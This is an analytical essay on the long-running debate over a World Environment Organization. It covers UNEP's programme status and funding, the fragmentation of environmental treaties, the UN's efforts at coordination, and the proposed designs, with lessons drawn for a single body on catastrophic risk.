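# The World Environment Organization debate and what it implies for a single body on catastrophic risk

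## What was a World Environment Organization meant to change?

A World Environment Organization (WEO) is a proposed international body that would do for the environment roughly what the World Health Organization (WHO) does for health. No such body exists, though scholars and governments have debated one since about 1970. The handbook entry *World Environment Organization* (2020) traces the idea to George F. Kennan, an American foreign-policy strategist, who wanted a small group of advanced nations to form an International Environmental Agency. Later versions have had many names, including "Global Environment Organization" and "United Nations Environment Organization". In 2012 the member states of the European Union and of the African Union supported one version, which would have given the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) the same legal status as WHO.

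These plans respond to a complaint about fragmentation, the division of one policy field among many legally separate arrangements. Governments have made environmental commitments in hundreds of treaties, and each of the main ones has its own governing meeting, staff and budget. UNEP, which the UN General Assembly set up in 1972, cannot direct any of them. A WEO would replace UNEP with an organization of higher legal rank that has its own members, budget and powers, and closer ties to the treaties. Some plans would keep the treaties legally separate, while others would merge them into the new organization.

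The dispute also bears on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of harm severe enough to damage human well-being worldwide. Governments manage these risks too through separate regimes, each with its own rules, bodies and procedures for one problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency deal with nuclear weapons and materials, the Biological Weapons Convention with germ warfare, WHO with pandemics, and the UN climate convention with global warming. Some people propose a single umbrella body over several of these regimes. No such body exists, so there is no direct evidence of how it would perform. The environmental debate offers a comparison, because governments considered a similar change for decades, mostly declined it, and carried out a small part of it.

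### How an environmental treaty works

A multilateral environmental agreement (MEA) is a treaty among several states on an environmental problem. It usually creates a small institution along with its rules. The states that ratify the treaty, called its parties, meet every year or every few years at a Conference of the Parties (COP). There they decide which chemicals to restrict or which species to protect, what the staff should work on, and how much to spend. Between meetings, a permanent staff called the secretariat carries out those decisions and prepares for the next meeting.

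UNEP's *Relationship between the United Nations Environment Programme and multilateral environmental agreements* (2014) explains that the parties to a treaty pay for its secretariat, and that the secretariat answers to them for its work. The conference of the parties determines the secretariat's structure by approving its budget. As an exception, UNEP has sometimes paid part of the cost in a treaty's early years, as it did for the first four years of the convention on migratory species.

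Employment complicates this, because a COP is not a UN organ and has no authority to open an office or appoint staff inside the UN. Several COPs have therefore asked UNEP to supply their secretariats. The staff who serve CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, are UNEP employees under UN staff rules. The head of that secretariat answers to the COP for the programme of work and, as a UN official, to UNEP's Executive Director. For the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals, UNEP supplies one part of the secretariat and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization supplies the other.

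None of this gives UNEP authority over the treaties. UNEP describes the relationship as contractual, between two legally distinct authorities with "no hierarchy between them". UNEP's governing body can urge a COP to do something, but the COP can ignore it. UNEP also cannot spend money from one treaty's parties on another treaty.

A simpler reason each COP makes its own decisions is that the treaties have different members. The United States, for example, belongs to CITES but has never ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity. Even after a formal merger, a single meeting that decided for both treaties would have to settle whether American delegates could vote on biodiversity rules that do not bind their country.

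### A programme and a specialized agency

UNEP is a UN programme, while WHO is a specialized agency. Much of the WEO debate is about the difference between these two kinds of body, which lies in how they are created, who belongs to them, who pays for them, and whether they can adopt treaties.

The General Assembly creates a UN programme by resolution, and the programme stays subordinate to the Assembly. A specialized agency has its own treaty, usually called a constitution, and a separate agreement that links it to the UN. In the preamble of the WHO Constitution, for example, the contracting states establish the organization as a specialized agency under Article 57 of the UN Charter. The General Assembly can therefore remake a programme by vote, while a new agency needs a negotiated treaty that each country then ratifies at home.

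It follows that states do not join UNEP. During UNEP's first four decades, its Governing Council had 58 member states elected by the General Assembly, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *OECPR-7 and UNEA-7* (2025) recounts. In 2012–13 the General Assembly opened the council to every UN member and renamed it the UN Environment Assembly (UNEA). No parliament had to ratify the change. By contrast, states join WHO individually and can leave it. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* describes the organization trimming its plans after losing the United States, its biggest donor.

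Advocates of a WEO have often hoped that higher status would bring assessed contributions, meaning dues that each member owes, in place of voluntary ones. UNEP relies mostly on voluntary contributions. Hunte (2025), in *Review of management and administration in the United Nations Environment Programme*, a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found that assessed money from the UN's regular budget made up $47.1 million of UNEP's $1.35 billion total income in 2022–23, or around 3 per cent. Governments also pay voluntarily into UNEP's Environment Fund, which has never reached its target of $100 million a year. Donors had tied most of the remaining income to particular projects, so UNEP's managers could freely allocate only about 16 per cent of their resources.

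WHO members, by contrast, owe dues. The World Health Assembly, the meeting of all member states, adopts the scale and, under the Constitution, may suspend the vote of a member that does not pay. Yet according to WHO (2025), dues made up only 16 per cent of the approved budget in 2020–21. Members have since agreed to raise them, by 20 per cent in the 2024–25 budget and by 20 per cent again in May 2025, aiming to cover half the core budget by 2030–31. Even so, WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

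So a body's legal form does not determine how it is funded. UNEP's *The Environmental Dimension of IFSD*, a set of legal questions and answers prepared before the 2012 Rio conference on sustainable development, notes that no rule obliges a specialized agency to have assessed dues, and that the International Telecommunication Union lets each member choose its own class of contribution. Converting UNEP into a specialized agency would also end its share of the UN regular budget, because specialized agencies are financially independent.

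The power to adopt treaties is the difference that is easiest to overrate. WHO's Constitution allows the Health Assembly to adopt conventions by a two-thirds vote, after which each member decides whether to accept them. UNEP has no such power. It can bring governments together to negotiate, and has done so with some success for the ozone agreements, the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Minamata Convention on mercury. But the states adopted each of these treaties themselves, and each treaty came with a new governing body. UNEP argued in the same brief that an agency able to adopt treaties itself would slow the growth in the number of these bodies. WHO's history gives some reason to doubt this, since the tobacco control convention that the Health Assembly adopted in 2003 has its own COP and secretariat.

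An agency also differs in smaller ways. It chooses its own head, writes its own financial rules and may ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions, all without going through the General Assembly. These powers make it more independent, but they give it no authority over a treaty whose parties have not agreed to it.

### How many treaties there are

The number of multilateral environmental agreements (MEAs) depends on what one counts. The University of Oregon's *International Environmental Agreements (IEA) Database Project*, which the political scientist Ronald Mitchell began in 2002 and Université Laval now maintains, lists over 1,100. That figure is too high for present purposes because the database counts every amendment as an agreement and includes treaties that states have terminated or that never entered into force. Stakeholder Forum's *International environmental governance*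 puts the number of registered MEAs in force at more than 250.

Most of these agreements matter little to a would-be world organization, since many cover a single sea, river or region. Inter Press Service's *How Clustering Multilateral Environmental Agreements Can Bring Multiple Benefits to the Environment* quotes Felix Dodds and Chris Spence, two advocates of UN environmental reform, who estimate that perhaps 20 to 30 are core global treaties with broad participation. The estimate is rough, but it gives the right scale for the WEO debate, which concerns dozens of institutions rather than a thousand.

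UNEP hosts the secretariats of only some environmental treaties. At a UN briefing for the General Assembly on 29 June 2026, UNEP's Executive Director, Inger Andersen, gave the number as 17. UNEP's *Global environmental commitments* gives 15, of which eight are global and seven regional. The figures probably differ because of what they include, since Hunte counted 15 secretariats under UNEP's administration and, separately, two action plans. UNEP does not host some of the most important treaties. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change has its own secretariat in Bonn, and the convention on desertification is also hosted outside UNEP.

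This creates a great deal of paperwork for governments. At the same United Nations briefing, Simon Stiell, the head of the climate secretariat, said that an inventory across climate, nature and pollution had listed more than 40 separate reporting mechanisms. A large environment ministry can assign people to each, but one with only a handful of officials will miss deadlines and meetings.

### The ladder of consolidation

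People on both sides of the debate speak of "consolidating" the treaties but often mean quite different things by it. Consolidation can be any step that joins separate bodies, from a shared payroll office to a single treaty. The table sorts these steps into five levels, from loosest to tightest.

| Rung | What the bodies share | What stays separate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Information, plans, common positions | Staff, money, decisions | The Environment Management Group (EMG), in which about 50 UN bodies meet under UNEP's head |
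| Shared services | Office work such as finance, recruitment and legal support | Policy staff and decisions | UNEP's advisory unit for the secretariats it hosts |
| Joint secretariat | One staff, normally under one chief | COPs and treaty obligations | The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm (BRS) conventions on hazardous waste and chemicals |
| Joint decision-making | Meetings, and in the strong form a single body that decides for several treaties | The treaties themselves | In the weak form, the BRS conventions' simultaneous COPs |
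| Legal merger | Founding act, membership, budget, governing body | Nothing | The planned merger of two UN training institutes |

Reformers often call the middle of this ladder "clustering", which means grouping related treaties so that they share meetings, staff or procedures but remain legally separate.

Treaty secretariats already routinely share services. Hunte asked them about the administrative support they get through UNEP, and two thirds of those that replied called the arrangements effective or very effective, though only half thought them the most efficient solution in quality, time and cost. These are decent results for administrative support, but they don't show whether the treaties' policies fit together any better.

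The fourth rung needs some care because the parties to several treaties can meet together without deciding as one body. In February 2010 the parties to the three BRS conventions held simultaneous COPs in Bali and agreed to joint services and joint management for their secretariats. Each COP adopted the decision separately, and UNEP cites it under three numbers. A single COP with authority over all three treaties would have needed to adopt it only once. The parties did not create such a body in Bali, so their case counts as joint decision-making only in the weak sense.

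How hard it is to merge international bodies legally depends on who has authority over them. Inter Press Service's *Nature and the Environment* (2026) reports that the General Assembly has agreed to combine the UN System Staff College and the UN Institute for Training and Research into one institute. Both exist because of Assembly decisions, so the Assembly could merge them with another decision. Environmental treaties are harder to merge because each has its own set of parties, which cannot dissolve another treaty.

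Turning UNEP into a specialized agency would change UNEP's standing but leave the treaties as they were. The agency that UNEP sketched before Rio would have had a conference of ministers whose recommendations the COPs would have had to take into account, but the COPs would have kept their autonomy. A government could therefore favour a WEO and oppose any merger of treaties, or want the treaties to share a secretariat and see no need for a WEO.

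The current reform proposals are mostly among the more modest options. In March 2025 the UN Secretary-General launched UN80, a UN-wide reform and cost-cutting initiative, and asked the heads of UNEP and the climate secretariat to lead its work on the environment. *UN 80 Initiative. Work Package # 27. Environment* (Dodds, 2026) reproduces the ten recommendations they put to the General Assembly that June. Strengthening the EMG is a coordination measure, while common registration and pooled support for meetings are shared services. The most ambitious recommendation, to explore consolidation "where feasible", leaves the choice to governments. Andersen told the United Nations meeting that it concerned smaller conventions, not big ones such as climate, and suggested that governments might bring the mercury convention in with the three BRS treaties. None of the ten recommendations would make UNEP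 a specialized agency.

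## Why did UNEP fail to coordinate the UN's environmental work?

The EMG, which the UN80 recommendations would strengthen, is the fifth in a line of committees that UN bodies have used since 1972 to coordinate their environmental work. UNEP's head chairs it, as UNEP's head did for the first. Governments made coordination a central part of UNEP's job, and even its defenders call its record mixed, though they disagree with its critics about the cause. The WEO debate depends partly on that cause, since many WEO plans would mainly change UNEP's legal status. If UNEP struggled for other reasons, its successor could struggle too.

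### What governments created in 1972

UNEP's founding document is the UN General Assembly's *Institutional and financial arrangements for international environmental co-operation* (1972), usually known as resolution 2997. The Assembly adopted it on 15 December, after a conference in Stockholm on the human environment. Under the resolution, a Governing Council of 58 states, 39 of them from Africa, Asia and Latin America, would recommend policies and provide "general policy guidance" for environmental programmes throughout the UN. A "small secretariat" under an Executive Director would coordinate those programmes and assess how well they worked. A voluntary Environment Fund would pay some or all of the cost of new environmental projects by other UN bodies. An Environment Co-ordination Board, chaired by the Executive Director, would bring those bodies together and report to the Council every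 year.

The resolution's wording shows the limits of UNEP's authority. The Assembly "decides" matters concerning UNEP itself, but it only "invites" the other organizations of the UN system to do whatever coordinated programmes may require. It could hardly have gone further, because under the UN Charter it can only make recommendations to specialized agencies such as the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

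Suppose the Council had concluded that an FAO irrigation programme was destroying wetlands. It could recommend a change, and the Executive Director could raise the matter at the Board, where FAO's representative sat as an equal. FAO's managers would then weigh the request against a work programme and budget that FAO's own member states had adopted and that UNEP could not amend. The Executive Director could offer money from the Fund for a better design. As a last resort, the Council could complain to the General Assembly, which could make its own recommendation. FAO could refuse at every stage and lose only the money on offer.

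The same governments belonged to both bodies and could in principle have settled such a conflict themselves, but many did not coordinate their own ministries either. In *Management Review of Environmental Governance within the United Nations System*, a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, Inomata (2008) found that some developing countries had scattered responsibility for environmental treaties across many ministries, with little central authority over them.

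Other UN bodies also had reasons to ignore UNEP. Officials in development organizations told Inomata that environmental damage follows from poverty, so ending poverty would reverse it. Officials who believe this have little reason to change a poverty programme on UNEP's advice. The officials meant their projects to follow environmental rules, but Inomata saw little sign that they were consciously trying to help countries comply with the treaties.

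### From the Board to the EMG

A group of "designated officials" replaced the Environment Co-ordination Board, and then gave way to an inter-agency coordination group and, in 1993, a committee on sustainable development. UNEP also had a planning document, the System-Wide Medium-Term Environment Programme, which covered the environmental activities of every UN organization. It had two editions, for 1984 to 1989 and 1990 to 1995. The committee of UN agency heads called it useful "as a compilation of activities and as a coordinating tool". This is faint praise, since a compilation mostly records what agencies already intend to do, but the document did let UNEP see what the other agencies were doing.

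UNEP lost this tool as well in 1998, when the General Assembly decided that the UN's general medium-term plan would no longer set policy for the whole system. The environment programme was part of that plan, so it stopped applying system-wide too. UNEP's later strategies have covered only UNEP. In 2001 the agency heads also disbanded the sustainable development committee and set up separate groups on subjects such as water, oceans and energy.

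The UN Environment Management Group (EMG) came out of a crisis at UNEP. Biermann, Davies and van der Grijp (2009) recount in *Environmental policy integration and the architecture of global environmental governance* that the UN's internal oversight office harshly criticized UNEP's management in 1997. Its inspectors found that UNEP lacked a clear role, and that neither staff nor outsiders knew what the role should be. A task force under Klaus Töpfer, then UNEP's head, later reviewed the UN's environmental work. According to the EMG, the task force found substantial overlaps and gaps, as well as unrecognized links between programmes, and it proposed the EMG as the remedy. UNEP (2004) records that in February 2002 environment ministers agreed that the EMG was the "instrument at the inter-agency level" that UNEP's council needed, and that it should report to them annually. The Board of 1972 was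 also an inter-agency body that was meant to report annually.

By 2008 the EMG had achieved little. Inomata reported that it had failed to persuade its members to adopt common policies even on purchasing, energy use and waste in their own offices. Only two UN bodies, the UN University and the International Atomic Energy Agency, had adopted the standard international system for managing an organization's environmental impact. In 2004 UNEP's own evaluators reported that donors were funding 60,000 environment-related UN projects, and asked for a shared information system to track them. Three years later UNEP still had no such system and could give Inomata only a sample list of 49 joint projects. UNEP's council had also asked repeatedly for a strategy that set out which agency did what, but had not received one.

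In the 2025 review of UNEP, Hunte describes the EMG's current work as consolidating data and finding where members' activities complement each other, as in its recent common approaches to biodiversity and pollution. Hunte suggests that the EMG might work better if it also reported to the committee of UN agency heads, as the 1972 Board did. This would give the EMG a more senior audience, but it would not change what UNEP could do when an agency refused to cooperate.

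### Money and staff

The Environment Fund was UNEP's only means of offering other agencies something they wanted. Under the original plan, agencies would come to UNEP for money for new environmental projects, and UNEP could shape the projects in return. This depended on the Fund being large compared with the agencies' other sources of money. Inomata found that the Fund had stopped being the main source of money for international environmental initiatives, because contributions were inadequate and states disagreed about UNEP's financial role. The Fund had also become passive, responding only to requests from agencies, treaty bodies or non-governmental organizations.

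Inomata's spending figures, which the table gives in millions of US dollars, show how the balance moved.

| Spending on | 1993 | 2000 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP's environmental protection work | 89.8 | 139.8 | 132.5 |
| Core activities of treaties administered by the UN or UNEP | 6.8 | 45.0 | 78.3 |
| Environmental projects of other UN bodies | 149.4 | 176.7 | 332.7 |
| All UN development operations | 5,153.3 | 6,494 | 16,368.4 |

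UNEP's spending grew by about half over these 13 years, while the treaties' core spending grew more than elevenfold. The table understates the treaties' funds in 2006 because it leaves out money beyond their core budgets. Including that money, Inomata put the funds available that year at $301.0 million for the global treaties and $136.5 million for UNEP, out of roughly $1.65 billion for environmental work across the UN. UNEP was trying to coordinate this work with about 8 per cent of the money.

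Multilateral environmental funding then grew quickly. *Post-Rio+20 Review of Environmental Governance within the United Nations System* (Inomata and Cazeau, 2014) put it at $1.8 billion in 2006, slightly above the earlier estimate, and $4.0 billion in 2012. UNEP has shared in this growth, and its approved budget for 2024–25 was $872.9 million. WHO, a large specialized agency, has a budget for 2026–27 that is almost five times as big, even after recent cuts.

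The source of the money has probably mattered more than the amount. By Hunte's figures, 38 per cent of UNEP's income in 2022–23, or about $510 million, came from the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund that helps developing countries carry out environmental treaties. UNEP earns this money by running projects for the fund, which is nearly the reverse of the 1972 plan for UNEP to pay other agencies to take up environmental work. Governments had agreed that at least 30 per cent of the money they gave the UN system for such activities should be flexible, but for UNEP the share was about half that. Although 94 states had contributed to UNEP's own Environment Fund by the end of 2024, ten contributors supplied around three quarters of its income that year.

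UNEP's workforce has grown mainly through people hired on non-staff contracts. Between 2020 and 2024 their number rose from 784 to 1,450, while the number of staff rose from 1,268 to 1,383. Hunte linked the growth in non-staff contracts to an increase in money that donors had reserved for particular projects. People hired to deliver these projects are not available to coordinate the UN's environmental work. In April 2025 UNEP also began an internal review to fit the organization into a reduced budget of $70 million, partly by cutting posts, according to its *Management Response* (2025).

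### How the treaties moved out of reach

UNEP might still have coordinated a good deal if the new environmental treaties had been placed under it, but the most important one, the climate convention, was not. UNEP was an obvious host for the negotiations, because it had founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with the World Meteorological Organization in 1988 and had recently steered the ozone treaties to agreement. Instead, in December 1990, the General Assembly passed resolution 45/212, which set up a negotiating committee under the Assembly's own auspices and gave UNEP and the meteorological organization a supporting role. Developing countries in particular wanted the talks in the Assembly, where every state has a seat. Biermann and colleagues note that governments in the South often treat climate change as a core issue of economic development, and on that view an environment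 programme with a council of 58 states was the wrong place to negotiate.

The 1992 climate convention and the desertification convention that followed it received secretariats with independent status, which their conferences of the parties secured through agreements with the UN. Inomata put the Convention on Biological Diversity partly in the same group. Even the treaties that UNEP hosts mostly have separate secretariats. Specialized agencies tend to administer treaties as part of their ordinary work, as the International Maritime Organization did with 50 conventions and protocols. A UN regional commission ran five environmental conventions and 12 protocols from a division with only 20 regular professional staff.

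Inomata thought the separate secretariats were expensive. He compared the average core budget per treaty for the UN's and UNEP's global treaties with the average for the conventions of five UN agencies. Between 1992–93 and 2004–05, the average rose by a factor of 4.7 in the first group and 1.2 in the second. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to waste and how much to extra work. The first group grew from six treaties to 12 and included the climate convention, whose parties spent the period negotiating and launching the Kyoto Protocol. The second contained well over 200 conventions, many of them old labour or shipping agreements that probably needed little work each year.

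UNEP was partly responsible for the fragmentation of environmental treaties, since it often encouraged separate secretariats for the treaties it sponsored. In 2003, for example, it hosted an interim secretariat in Vienna for a new convention on the Carpathian mountains. UNEP also convened ten coordination meetings of treaty secretariats, and the last, in 2004, agreed that UNEP should look for conflicts between treaties and follow up on the parties' decisions. Inomata found that these agreements had no effect, mainly because governments had not backed them with adequate decisions of their own. In 2002 ministers had asked UNEP's council to review periodically how effective the treaties were. But they allowed UNEP to help with coordination only if the treaties' conferences of the parties requested it, and a council of 58 states had little standing to judge treaties with many more parties.

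UNEP's role inside developing countries was also shrinking. In 2004, UNEP agreed with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) that UNDP would carry out and coordinate projects in the field. UNEP and the treaties would do so only when their own funding bodies gave them a specific project. Almost all the independent treaty secretariats told Inomata that the UN's country planning had little relevance to their work. UN country teams had never invited the Basel Convention's regional centres in Beijing and Cairo to take part.

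### What the UN's inspectors found

The Joint Inspection Unit, which examines the management of UN bodies, has reviewed this field three times. For the 2008 report, Inomata sent questionnaires to UN organizations, treaty secretariats and outside bodies such as the World Bank, interviewed their officials and asked them to comment on a draft. He concluded that UN bodies had never drawn a clear line between protecting the environment and promoting sustainable development, and that no single plan covered them all. Similar work therefore went on under both headings. He made 12 recommendations, none of which was to make UNEP a specialized agency. The main ones were that the General Assembly should settle a division of labour, restore a system-wide environmental plan and find ways to run new treaties without creating new secretariats.

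Six years later Inomata and Cazeau repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They covered 28 UN entities and 21 secretariats of treaties and funds, held more than 80 interviews, and surveyed who was working on each of 29 environmental topics. UN bodies crowded into subjects that attract media attention, such as climate change and the green economy, and gave lower priority to desertification and the poorest countries. The inspectors could not calculate the cost of the duplication because the UN had no reliable statistics on what its bodies spent in these areas.

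The inspectors found some progress, including the combined management of the BRS secretariats and the opening of UNEP's governing body to all states. Yet they concluded that most of the 2008 findings still held. One reason is that UN bodies had acted on little of the advice. By the Unit's count, they had accepted 41.1 per cent of the 2008 recommendations and carried out 30 per cent of those, or about one in eight overall. The inspectors again asked for regular data on who does what, this time as a report every two years to UNEP's new assembly. They also wanted that assembly to consider the annual reports that the climate, biodiversity and desertification conventions send to the General Assembly.

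The two reports are not fully independent, because Inomata wrote the first and co-wrote the second. The conclusion that the old findings still held therefore came partly from the person who had made them. Both reports also rely heavily on what officials said about their own organizations. They are good evidence that nobody had a full picture of the UN's environmental work, but weaker evidence about the consequences of this disorder, and they do not measure whether it harmed the environment.

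Hunte's 2025 review covers a different subject, UNEP's internal management, and draws on broader evidence, including documents, interviews with managers and a survey answered by more than 1,000 UNEP personnel. Too few government representatives answered their surveys for Hunte to judge whether universal membership had improved UNEP's governance. In January 2022, only 5 per cent of UNEP's recorded partnership agreements were with other UN entities. Hunte made eight formal recommendations, on matters such as delegated authority, fund-raising, risk management and the role of the ambassadors who oversee UNEP between assemblies. None dealt with coordinating the UN system, and Hunte only informally suggested a new reporting line for the EMG.

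In its response that August, UNEP accepted all five recommendations addressed to its Executive Director and left the other three to its governing bodies. It promised to issue new rules on delegated authority and appoint a chief risk officer from existing staff by the end of 2025, and to produce a strategy for sharing knowledge by the end of 2026. These are sensible changes for an organization that had outgrown its procedures, but they will not do much to increase its influence over others.

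### Was programme status to blame?

Many advocates of a WEO blame UNEP's legal form. According to Biermann and colleagues, these advocates argue that being only a programme has limited UNEP's funding, staff, standing and mandate. Biermann and colleagues conclude that turning UNEP into a specialized agency, while streamlining other bodies, is the most promising option in the longer term.

Maria Ivanova, a scholar of environmental governance who has written a history of UNEP, disagrees. In *Institutional design and UNEP reform* (2012), she argues that UNEP's shortcomings have "little inherent connection to its institutional form" and that changing its status would not fix them. She argues that UNEP should instead become what she calls an anchor institution, the body around which others organize their environmental work. She thinks the necessary reforms would go deeper than a change of status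 but would probably be easier to achieve.

The history of the coordinating machinery mostly supports her view. In 1985 UNEP had a UN-wide plan and few rival funds. By 2005 it had lost the plan and had many more rivals. Its legal form was the same in both years, so legal form alone cannot explain the decline. Agency status would also have done little for the wetlands in the earlier example, because one specialized agency has no more power over another's budget than UNEP has over FAO's.

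The argument from legal form is stronger for treaties, because specialized agencies often run their conventions in-house and UNEP mostly does not. But Inomata suggested two remedies that would not require a new agency. UNEP could adopt and administer treaties itself if all states belonged to its council, or the General Assembly could adopt them and hand them to UNEP.

A second explanation is that governments made UNEP weak on purpose. Ivanova's *The Untold Story of the World's Leading Environment Institution* (2021) rejects the charge that UNEP was "deficient by design". On her account, its founders wanted a small, fast body at the centre of the UN that would set norms and develop policy while larger organizations did the work, and UNEP has delivered much of this, though not all. The "small secretariat", the voluntary fund and the reference to other agencies' "sectoral responsibilities" fit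 both explanations, so the text of the resolution cannot settle what the founders intended. Either way, they left the agencies free to refuse, so UNEP could coordinate them only if they had reason to listen to it.

Ivanova's explanation has stayed broadly the same over the years, though its wording has changed. Ivanova (2010), in *UNEP in Global Environmental Governance*, attributed UNEP's mixed record to design, leadership and location. This is consistent with her 2012 article because "design" here covers more than legal status. In the book, as UNEP summarizes it, she examines how politics, geography and individuals shaped UNEP's capacity, connections and credibility.

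UNEP's location in Nairobi, a choice with its own North–South politics, may be part of the reason. Northeastern University's *Location Effects of the UN Environment Program (UNEP) in Nairobi Kenya*, a summary of Ivanova's findings, lists problems with security, communications, infrastructure, and recruiting and keeping staff. UNEP also works by persuasion, which is harder at a distance. Most of the treaty secretariats it administers are elsewhere, and only 94 of the 149 states accredited to it in 2024 had a mission in Nairobi. But distance cannot fully explain the failure, since an agency head in the same building would have been just as free to refuse.

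Poor funding explains more of the failure, but only in the sense that UNEP lacked money it could offer to other agencies on its own terms. Its total income has grown a great deal, but its ability to coordinate has not grown with it.

The ozone treaties are the best evidence for the role of leadership. Dialogue Earth's *UNEP at 50* quotes Ivanova's view that tackling the ozone crisis is perhaps UNEP's greatest success. She writes that UNEP combined scientific assessment, policy development and coordination across governments and the UN, and that its leaders "committed fully" to the problem. UNEP did this as a programme, from Nairobi, with a voluntary fund, so none of these handicaps made success impossible.

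But ozone was also an easier case than most. It concerned a limited set of industrial chemicals, and governments could write new rules for them without taking work away from an existing agency. The main ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, also has independent expert panels, and the parties need their recommendations before they can change its controls. The treaty has its own fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of phasing out the chemicals. Rich countries contribute to it every three years on a fixed scale, and Inomata credited much of the fund's success to this steady flow of money. UN agencies that wanted to run projects with the fund's money had to serve the treaty's goals, and UNEP could never require as much of them through the Board or the EMG.

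## What designs were proposed, and how would a merger work in law?

Most designs for a WEO would give a central body its own experts or its own money, both of which the ozone treaty has. The designs differ much more over which treaties that body would run and which governments would control it. *Reviewing Proposals for a World Environmental Organisation* (Lodefalk and Whalley, 2002) compares seventeen proposals, some modeled on the International Labour Organization and others on the world trade regime.

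### Kennan, Esty and the economists

In *To Prevent a World Wasteland*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1970, Kennan (1971) complained that many international bodies promoted exploiting the resources that needed protection. He wanted a "watchdog" with no other duties. Roughly ten leading industrial nations, including communist ones, would found it with the Scandinavian countries and perhaps Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Each government would then step back and name a scientific institution, such as its academy of sciences, to help staff and supervise the agency. Governments would still have to bargain, but only after scientists had worked out what the environment needed.

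Kennan's agency would first collect information, review the work of other organizations, and recommend standards, new treaties or mergers. It would not take over any treaties at the start. Later, if new treaties allowed it, the agency could enforce rules on the high seas, in outer space and in other places outside any country's territory. Kennan thought the cost might eventually reach one per cent of the founders' military budgets. He rejected universal membership because it would slow decisions and bring in many poorer countries that, in his view, could contribute little. Two years later, the General Assembly did nearly the opposite and gave Africa, Asia and Latin America most of the seats on UNEP's council.

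In *Greening the GATT* (1994), Daniel Esty, a professor of environmental law at Yale, recommended a Global Environmental Organization to stand beside the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty from which the World Trade Organization (WTO) grew. The argument was economic. A country whose pollution crosses a border keeps the benefits of production but passes on part of the harm. A few countries can negotiate a solution, but bargaining among many is impractical, and Esty concluded in *A Global Environment Organization* that they need a regulator on the same scale as the problem. Trade offered a precedent, since governments that had raised tariffs against one another before the Second World War later gave up some sovereignty to stop doing so.

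Esty thought UNEP and the UN Commission on Sustainable Development, a forum governments set up after the 1992 Rio conference, were beyond repair. His new organization would replace both and bring the scattered treaties together, as the World Intellectual Property Organization had done for patents and copyright. Lodefalk and Whalley list unanimity as the decision rule in his 1994 design. That rule fits poorly with his diagnosis, because it gives a veto to every country that profits from polluting its neighbours.

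The economists Whalley and Zissimos accepted the diagnosis but not the regulator. Their paper *A World Environmental Organization?* (2000) drew on Ronald Coase's argument that polluters and their victims can strike efficient bargains if nothing gets in the way. Their WEO would be a place to make such deals. Suppose a country promises to keep a fixed share of its land under forest for 20 years in return for payment from others. If they pay at once, the country can demand more later, but if they pay at the end, it has no assurance that the money will arrive. The WEO would hold the money and release it after checking the forest.

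This plan would transfer no treaties to the WEO, and the organization would need no rulebook. It would solve the problem of trust between buyer and seller, but each buyer would still have a reason to let others pay, because a forest's climate benefits also reach countries that pay nothing. Whalley and Zissimos wanted the WEO to package deals in ways that reduce this incentive. They also conceded that a government may not control what it sells, for instance when poor farmers are clearing the forest.

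### Biermann's models and the UNEO

Frank Biermann, a political scientist who has argued for a WEO since the 1990s, sorts the designs into three models. "Cooperation" would make UNEP a specialized agency and let the treaties keep their own COPs. "Centralization" would also bring the treaties and their secretariats into the agency. "Hierarchy" would give the agency power over states that have not agreed to its decisions.

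In *Institutional Reform of International Environmental Policy*, Biermann and Simonis (2000) dismissed hierarchical designs, such as an "environmental security council", as unrealistic. Such a council would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify. In 1989, 24 countries had called for a weaker body, an authority to protect the atmosphere that could act without unanimous agreement, but France was the only permanent member to sign.

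Biermann and Simonis instead proposed a World Environment and Development Organization, a design closer to centralization. It would absorb UNEP, the Commission on Sustainable Development, the Global Environment Facility and the secretariats of the larger treaties. The UN Development Programme would stay outside, partly because it was so much bigger than UNEP that it might dominate the new body. The organization could not impose sanctions and would rely on publishing how well each state kept its commitments.

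They took their voting rule from the ozone regime, where a decision needs two thirds of all parties, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrialized ones, so either group can block it. For funding, they suggested sources that governments could not easily withhold, such as a charge on air travel or a tax on currency trading. States would still have to agree to such a tax before it could be collected.

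A year later, Biermann (2001) proposed in *The Emerging Debate on the Need for a World Environment Organization* that governments upgrade UNEP first and leave the treaties alone for about a decade, then integrate them more closely, as the WTO had done with trade agreements. In a later paper, *Reforming Global Environmental Governance*, Biermann added that committees of the new organization's assembly could negotiate future treaties, which the members would then adopt.

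The United Nations Environment Organization (UNEO), the version that France and the European Union promoted in the 2000s, follows the cooperation model. *A United Nations Environment Organization* (Meyer-Ohlendorf and Knigge, 2007) describes it as a specialized agency with a plenary body, a smaller executive body and a secretariat. Hanschel's *UNEP plus X?* reports that more than 50 governments came to support the idea. It adds that a UNEO would close a legal gap, because UNEP has no legal personality of its own and so cannot enter into international agreements or claim damages.

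The name "UNEO" has caused some confusion because UNEP has used it for a weaker option, in which the General Assembly would re-establish UNEP as an "organization" by resolution. Every UN member would belong automatically, and no parliament would have to ratify anything. But the body would still answer to the Assembly, which would approve its budget and recommendations. For the stronger option, a specialized agency, UNEP gave an illustrative budget of $500 million every two years, half from dues and half from voluntary contributions.

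### Clustering and the Global Environment Agency

Clustering treaties does not require a new organization. Konrad von Moltke and Sebastian Oberthür, two scholars of environmental institutions, developed the idea during the same debate. Governments can cluster treaties by problem, such as putting chemicals treaties together, or by function, such as giving several wildlife treaties one reporting form. *International Environmental Governance for the 21st Century* (Simon 2011) lists clustering and a new organization as separate options, though governments can choose both.

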